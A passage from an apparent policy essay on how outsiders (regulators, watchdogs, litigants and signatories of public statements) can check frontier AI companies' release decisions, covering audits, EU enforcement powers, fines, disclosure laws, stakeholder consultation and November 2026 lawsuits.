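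Illinois provides another test, but an annual audit is too slow to decide most releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by November, so a yearly audit would mostly cover past launches. It could still influence later releases, because managers would expect an auditor to check their records.

The EU comes closest to giving outsiders a veto. The code requires companies to have independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model and can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can act after a model is on the market, but companies don't need its approval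 to release one.

The size of the penalty also matters. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. At a revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in that much in under eleven minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about eleven days of revenue. If skipping a test let a company launch a major model a month early, the EU's fine might deter it, but New York's would not.

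Information can be useful to outsiders who have no legal power. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group compared the release with OpenAI's published safety framework, and argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. Fortune (2026) reported that the penalties could run into millions of dollars. The state's attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under the law, would not say whether there was an investigation.

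The accusation shows how disclosure can help and where it falls short. The group could check OpenAI's conduct because the company had published its rules, and it could threaten legal consequences as well as embarrassment because the law forbids companies to break those rules. But OpenAI had written the rules itself. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the law's standard low because it "basically" requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, since strict rules are easier to break than vague ones.

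### A legal right to be consulted

*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) surveys other laws in the United States and Europe that address participation by the people an AI system affects. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that plans a risky use of personal data must assess the impact and, "where appropriate", ask the people concerned for their views. Colorado set up a task force on face recognition that had to include members of affected groups. Under a 2024 draft of California's privacy rules, a company's risk assessment "may" involve consumers or organisations that represent them.

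Most of these duties are weak, because an organisation can skip consultation if it decides it isn't appropriate, and can ignore what people say if it does consult them. Kaminski and Malgieri think this is partly because two groups support participation for different reasons. Community campaigners want a say over whether to use a system at all, while risk managers want to find problems early and carry on with the system. Legislators have tended to write rules that suit the risk managers.

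Kaminski and Malgieri want firmer duties, as well as money and information for the people who take part, whom they call "rights-holders" instead of stakeholders. They also want groups to have a right to contest a system already in use, and successful challenges to change the system's design or even end its use.

A right like this suits a hiring program better than a general-purpose model. Rejected applicants can find each other and show what the program did to them. People who might be hurt by a future cyber-attack don't know they are at risk, so a public body or a charity would have to bring the challenge for them.

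### The lawsuits and the statement of November 2026

In November 2026, outsiders tried three times to pressure AI companies without waiting for new laws. It is too early to know whether any of these attempts will change a release.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. If they won, they would have something close to a veto over all five companies at once, so none would fall behind the others. But a judge may be reluctant to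 halt a whole industry under a consumer protection law, and developers elsewhere could continue.

Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The suit concerns past harm, so it could affect future releases mainly by making accidents more expensive. In the two-company game, a company tested regardless of what its rival did if accidents were costly enough. A large judgment against OpenAI would raise the expected cost of an accident for every developer, including those that California never sues, while a small judgment could lower it.

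On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

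The signatories may not deserve credit for Anthropic's six-week training delay. Anthropic announced it twelve days after the statement but may already have decided on it by October, when its prospectus described a similar delay. The statement also doesn't seem to have frightened investors, who bought the shares anyway.

### Paperwork and delay

Critics of legal duties worry that companies will meet them on paper without becoming safer. New York City's experience with hiring software supports this concern. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit results for only 18. They couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the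 law covers their software. Wang and colleagues also warn that regulation can be heavy-handed and address the wrong problem.

The rules could also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. A company with billions in revenue can afford a compliance department more easily than a new rival can.

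Supporters can answer that the details of the law matter. The state laws place their heaviest duties on large developers, so start-ups are mostly unaffected and a company like OpenAI can't easily argue that it isn't covered. Publishing a framework that the company has already written causes no delay. Mandatory disclosure has also changed behaviour elsewhere. British companies, for example, cut their emissions after they had to report them. A shared duty to disclose would also help AI companies check on their rivals.

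This answer is strongest for laws that require information and weaker for audits and vetoes. An audit takes money and staff time, and its value depends on whether the auditor can access the company's records and report what it finds. A veto can also block good releases. The US government gave no specific reasons for its order in June, the only clear case of an outsider shutting down a leading AI model. A law could require the government to give its evidence, set a deadline and let a court review the decision. This would create more paperwork but let outsiders check whether the government was right to intervene.
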